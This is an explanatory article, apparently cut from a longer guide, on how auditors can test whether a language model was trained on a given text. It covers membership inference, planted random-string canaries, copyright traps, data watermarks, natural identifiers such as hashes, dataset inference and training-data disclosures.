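The first two claims are easy to confuse. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) mentions authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books. But a model could learn enough from a book's Wikipedia page to summarize the book. The third claim doesn't establish the second for every text in a collection, because a developer who used the collection may have skipped some of its documents.

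### Why ordinary membership tests fall short of proof

A membership test is convincing only if it rarely flags texts that the model didn't train on. To define this false-positive rate for a given text, Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who has collected the text and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The rate is the chance that the test flags the text when the developer has deleted it. Measuring it would require training many models without the text, which outsiders can't do because they lack a commercial developer's data, training procedure and budget.

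Auditors therefore estimate the false positive rate from other texts, but this estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a model is trained without a certain essay, and chance events in training make its loss on that essay either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Its loss on every other unseen text is 1. An auditor who flags any text with a loss below 0.5 will find no false positives among the other unseen texts, but the false positive rate for the essay is 50%.

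Choosing better comparison texts solves only part of the problem. To avoid the differences between old and new articles, some researchers compare papers from the month before the model's training cutoff with papers from the month after. This design doesn't test whether the model was trained on older papers, and if the developer last downloaded the archive a year before the cutoff, none of the papers from the month before it are in the training data.

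Authors could also compare a published text with their own unpublished drafts, but the final version is usually more polished, so a model may assign it a higher probability without having trained on either. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on reviews, news stories and fan pages, but on no text from the books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne".

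The argument has exceptions, most of which Zhang and colleagues name. Researchers who control the training can measure the error rate by retraining. Long recitations are also good evidence, because a model that hadn't trained on the text could have continued in many other ways. The false-positive rate is roughly at most the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a billion equally plausible continuations, it is at most about one in a million. Continuing "1 2 3 4" correctly isn't evidence that a model trained on a particular text, because there is only one plausible continuation.

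Other copies of a famous text make its exact wording by far the most likely output, so reciting the text can't show that a model trained on one particular copy.

Retraining is also unnecessary if someone chose the tested text at random from a known set. If the essay in the example were one of 1,000 texts, each equally likely to be tested, its 50% error rate would barely affect the overall error rate. The conformal test relies on a similar condition, that the suspect text and its controls are interchangeable. This condition is hard to justify for a published book, because nobody drew the book at random from a set of alternatives.

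### Ranking a random string

Publishers can meet this condition by adding the randomness themselves. A **canary** is a random string that someone plants in a text to find out later whether a model trained on it. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, draws one by lot, and hides it in the code of an article's web page, where readers won't see it. The newspaper keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, an auditor puts each of the 1,000 strings in the same place in the article and measures the model's loss on the string. If the published string has the lowest loss,

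p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 999) = 0.001

A model that had not been trained on the string would rank it first only once in 1,000 draws, on average. In general, if an auditor treats any rank up to *k* among *n* strings as evidence of training, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*n*.

The article's fame can't explain the result, because the surrounding text is the same for all 1,000 strings and each string was equally likely to be published. A model that memorized the rest of the article but was never trained on the published string would be no more likely to favor that string than any other. The string must also be meaningless, so that nobody discusses it or writes anything because of it. A name like "Harry Potter" would violate this condition because it has spread to other texts.

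The newspaper has to fix the list of strings and the scoring method in advance, and could leave both with a third party. It also has to report every test, because with 20 independent marks, the chance that at least one reaches a p-value of 0.001 by luck is about 2%.

A test with a hidden random string can show that a model trained on some copy of the marked page, but not which copy. If 50 sites reproduce the page with its string, a model that trained on only one of those sites can still rank the string first. The newspaper could give each licensed partner a different string to narrow the source to one partner's version and anything copied from it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found a similar limit in ordinary membership tests, which could identify a group of similar examples that a model had memorized but not which of them was in the training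 data.

### How often a model must meet the mark

The rank test controls false accusations, but it detects nothing unless the model has learned the string. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examines how much repetition this takes. The name comes from the fictitious streets that mapmakers drew to catch copyists. The researchers inserted machine-generated passages into Gutenberg books and included the books in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens.

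Passages inserted into a book up to 100 times were undetectable. Passages of 100 tokens inserted 1,000 times were detected with an AUC of 0.748, and less predictable passages were easier to detect. But these repetitions add 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average length of the books in the collection (98,000). An author would have to roughly double the length of a book to get a moderately reliable test, so this design is more suitable for websites that can hide the added text than for novels.

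Spreading a mark over many documents is more practical. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, append the same random string to every document in a collection, then compare the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, the test became more sensitive with longer strings and with more marked documents, up to about 200. When the researchers increased the training data to as much as 12 billion tokens, the mark became harder to detect in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly at all in one with 410 million.

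Wei and colleagues tested a much larger model, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, using strings that were already in its training data. They chose frequent hashes from Stack Exchange posts. A hash is a random-looking, fixed-length code that a program computes from a file. Their test reliably detected hashes that occurred more than about 90 times in the training data, and it detected some of the longest after only 12 occurrences.

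Two hashes that occurred many times scored poorly, and both were repeated within a single document. This may help explain why BLOOM needed far fewer repetitions than CroissantLLM, whose traps were each contained in one book. However, BLOOM is also far larger and was trained on about a tenth as much text.

Developers can remove marks, on purpose or by accident. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Readers don't notice the substitution, but it changes how the model splits words into tokens. Converting the lookalikes back to ordinary letters would erase the mark. Marks from several publishers also weakened one another. Deduplication could remove repeated strings, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* proposes traps that differ slightly from copy to copy.

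Another kind of watermark is in the choice of words. A publisher uses a language model that favours a secret set of words, and auditors later look for the same preference in the suspect model's output. Zhang and colleagues report that this works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. In a trillion-token corpus, that would be 50 billion tokens, far more than any single author could supply.

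### Random strings that are already there

Canaries don't help with text that is already online. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) proposed using random strings that people publish for other reasons, such as hashes, cryptocurrency addresses and the serial numbers in Java code. Because the format of these strings is known, an auditor can generate as many alternatives as needed. This partly answers Zhang and colleagues, because the published strings were drawn at random even though no one planned an audit.

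For each real identifier, the researchers generated 127 alternatives, put them in the same surrounding text, and ranked all 128 strings by combining several membership scores. If a model was not trained on the identifiers, their ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 128, so the researchers tested whether the ranks of 100 identifiers departed from this pattern.

The test flagged every training set it was tried on. On three Pythia models, the p-values were at most 0.0031 for the Pile and seven of its parts. On OLMo 7B, they were at most 0.0003 for seven sources. Seven tests on held-out data gave p-values between 0.066 and 0.96, so none was a false positive at the 0.01 threshold, but seven tests are too few to confirm a 1% error rate.

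For Stack Exchange, no single score separated real identifiers from generated ones with an AUC above 0.51 on the largest Pythia model, yet the combined test gave a p-value of 0.0001. The combined test may detect something that the separate scores miss, or it may detect a small difference in format between the real and generated identifiers. In other trials, generated identifiers with the wrong mix of capital and lowercase letters produced false positives. A test on held-out Stack Exchange posts would help decide between these explanations, but the main results don't include one.

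Copying is an even larger problem for natural identifiers than for canaries, because nobody chose them to be unique. The hash of an empty file, for example, appears in error messages and code all over the web, so a model can recognize it without having trained on a suspect collection that contains it. An auditor should use only identifiers that a thorough search finds nowhere else. Even then, a positive result shows that the model trained on text containing the identifiers, and how strongly it links that text to the collection depends on how complete the search was.

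### Testing a whole collection

Many texts contain no random strings. For these, *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combines weak evidence from a large set of texts. An author provides published texts that a developer may have used and private texts that no developer could have used. The auditor splits each group in half and computes 52 membership scores for every text. The auditor uses the first halves to learn which scores best separate published from private texts. The auditor then applies the resulting formula to the second halves and runs a t-test to check whether the published texts look more like training data on average.

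With 1,000 texts from each group, this method correctly identified the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile, and it produced no false positives when both groups were held-out text. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. The p-value threshold of 0.1 was lenient, since it allows a false positive in about one of every ten tests where both groups are held-out text.

The Pile comes with a random division into training and held-out files, but few authors have such a division of their own work. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) tried to create one by shuffling a single blogger's posts and splitting them into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group and used the other two as suspect and comparison texts. The model had trained on neither, but dataset inference flagged the suspect posts as training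 data every time, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

Shuffling makes the groups alike on average, but each post has its own subject, so a limited number of posts won't balance exactly. The test also used between 5 and 25 passages from each post. Passages from one post share names and vocabulary, so a t-test that treats them as independent will overstate the significance of small differences between the groups. Counting each post once would probably reduce the problem but leave much less evidence. Zhao and colleagues add that a dishonest author could exploit the method by supplying private texts that differ from the published ones.

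One proposed audit trains a generator on the author's own text to write artificial non-members. One classifier is then trained to distinguish real passages from generated ones using only their wording, and a second also uses the membership scores. Only the second classifier's improvement over the first counts as evidence of training. In principle, this comparison cancels the difference between human and machine text.

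Audits that compare real passages with generated ones need a lot of text from the source. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this method with 2,000 documents from each source, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. A test that always answered "not trained" would have got 16 right. The generated passages were so unlike the real ones that wording alone separated them with AUCs of about 0.8 to 0.9. When the generators were trained on nearly all of each source, 23 verdicts were correct. Few individual authors have written enough to train such a generator.

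Zarzecki and colleagues tried ordinary dataset inference on OLMo 2, using each benchmark's test questions for comparison. It flagged the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as training data at all three model sizes, although they say OLMo 2 was trained on neither. The training and test questions may differ in difficulty or style. Across 25 models and three audit methods, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

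Pairing each suspect text with a similar non-member works better. In the KTH experiment, 13 pairs were enough with the matched control, though the same number of unseen arXiv papers looked like training data when compared with Stack Exchange posts. An outsider would usually have a weaker reference, and Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs for the same sensitivity when they used only the published checkpoint from before mid-training. Both numbers are small, but an author who assembles pairs after publication can't recreate the random choice of which text in each pair went into training.

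### Searching the data and reading disclosures

A search of the training data avoids most of these statistical problems. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2 data for their candidate documents and replaced 156 that overlapped. A search can also identify the file that contains a passage, which no likelihood score can do. However, it misses paraphrases and short matches, and it covers only the data the developer released. To learn whether and how often the model trained on a file, an auditor also needs the sampling rates and the training order.

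Most developers of commercial models release far less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, about the top tenth by amount of content. A California law also requires a high-level summary of the datasets. These summaries could confirm that a developer used Wikipedia or a well-known code collection. They don't list individual pages or include the number of copies left after deduplication, and a small personal site would usually fall below the cutoff for domains.

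Courts and regulators can sometimes demand download logs and file lists. If complete, these records are the most direct evidence about a particular copy. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace them.

### A Wikipedia article, a code library and a personal essay

An auditor can show that a model knows an old, popular **Wikipedia article** by comparing its long continuations of that article with its continuations of articles it hasn't seen. If the model was trained on a broad web crawl, it almost certainly trained on some copy of the article, and the developer's published summary may confirm that Wikipedia was a source. Only the developer's files could show whether that copy came from Wikipedia or a mirror site. Planting a random string in the article to trace the source wouldn't work, because editors would probably remove it and mirrors would copy it if they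 didn't. Deleting one copy from the training data would rarely change the model's answers, so a claim that the model depends on Wikipedia requires an experiment that removes the whole group of related pages.

A popular code library offers better material for a test. The auditor should ignore its licence header and common import statements, which thousands of other projects share. Hashes in the library's release notes or test files could serve as natural identifiers if they appear nowhere else. Many do appear elsewhere, because other projects often record the hashes of the libraries they use and programmers copy whole repositories. A positive result would show that the model trained on the library or one of its copies. For future releases, the maintainers could add a different random string to each official download. This would identify which release the text came from, but not whether the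 model's developer got it from the official site or from someone's copy.

If an **obscure personal essay** exists on only one website, evidence that a model trained on any copy is also evidence that it trained on that website's copy. But the essay probably appeared in the training data at most once, and the KTH experiment could rarely identify a document the model had trained on only once, even with a matched control. A negative result would therefore be very weak evidence that the model didn't train on the essay.

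An essayist with a hundred published pieces could try dataset inference, but would need private pieces that closely match them, and the experiment with the blogger's posts shows how easily that comparison fails. Future work offers better prospects, because hiding the same random string in every new essay would allow a sound rank test. A hundred essays is close to the number of occurrences at which BLOOM reliably recognized hashes, but another model might need more, and a developer's software might strip the hidden text before training. For the essay already online, the practical options are searching whatever training data is open and asking the developer for its records.
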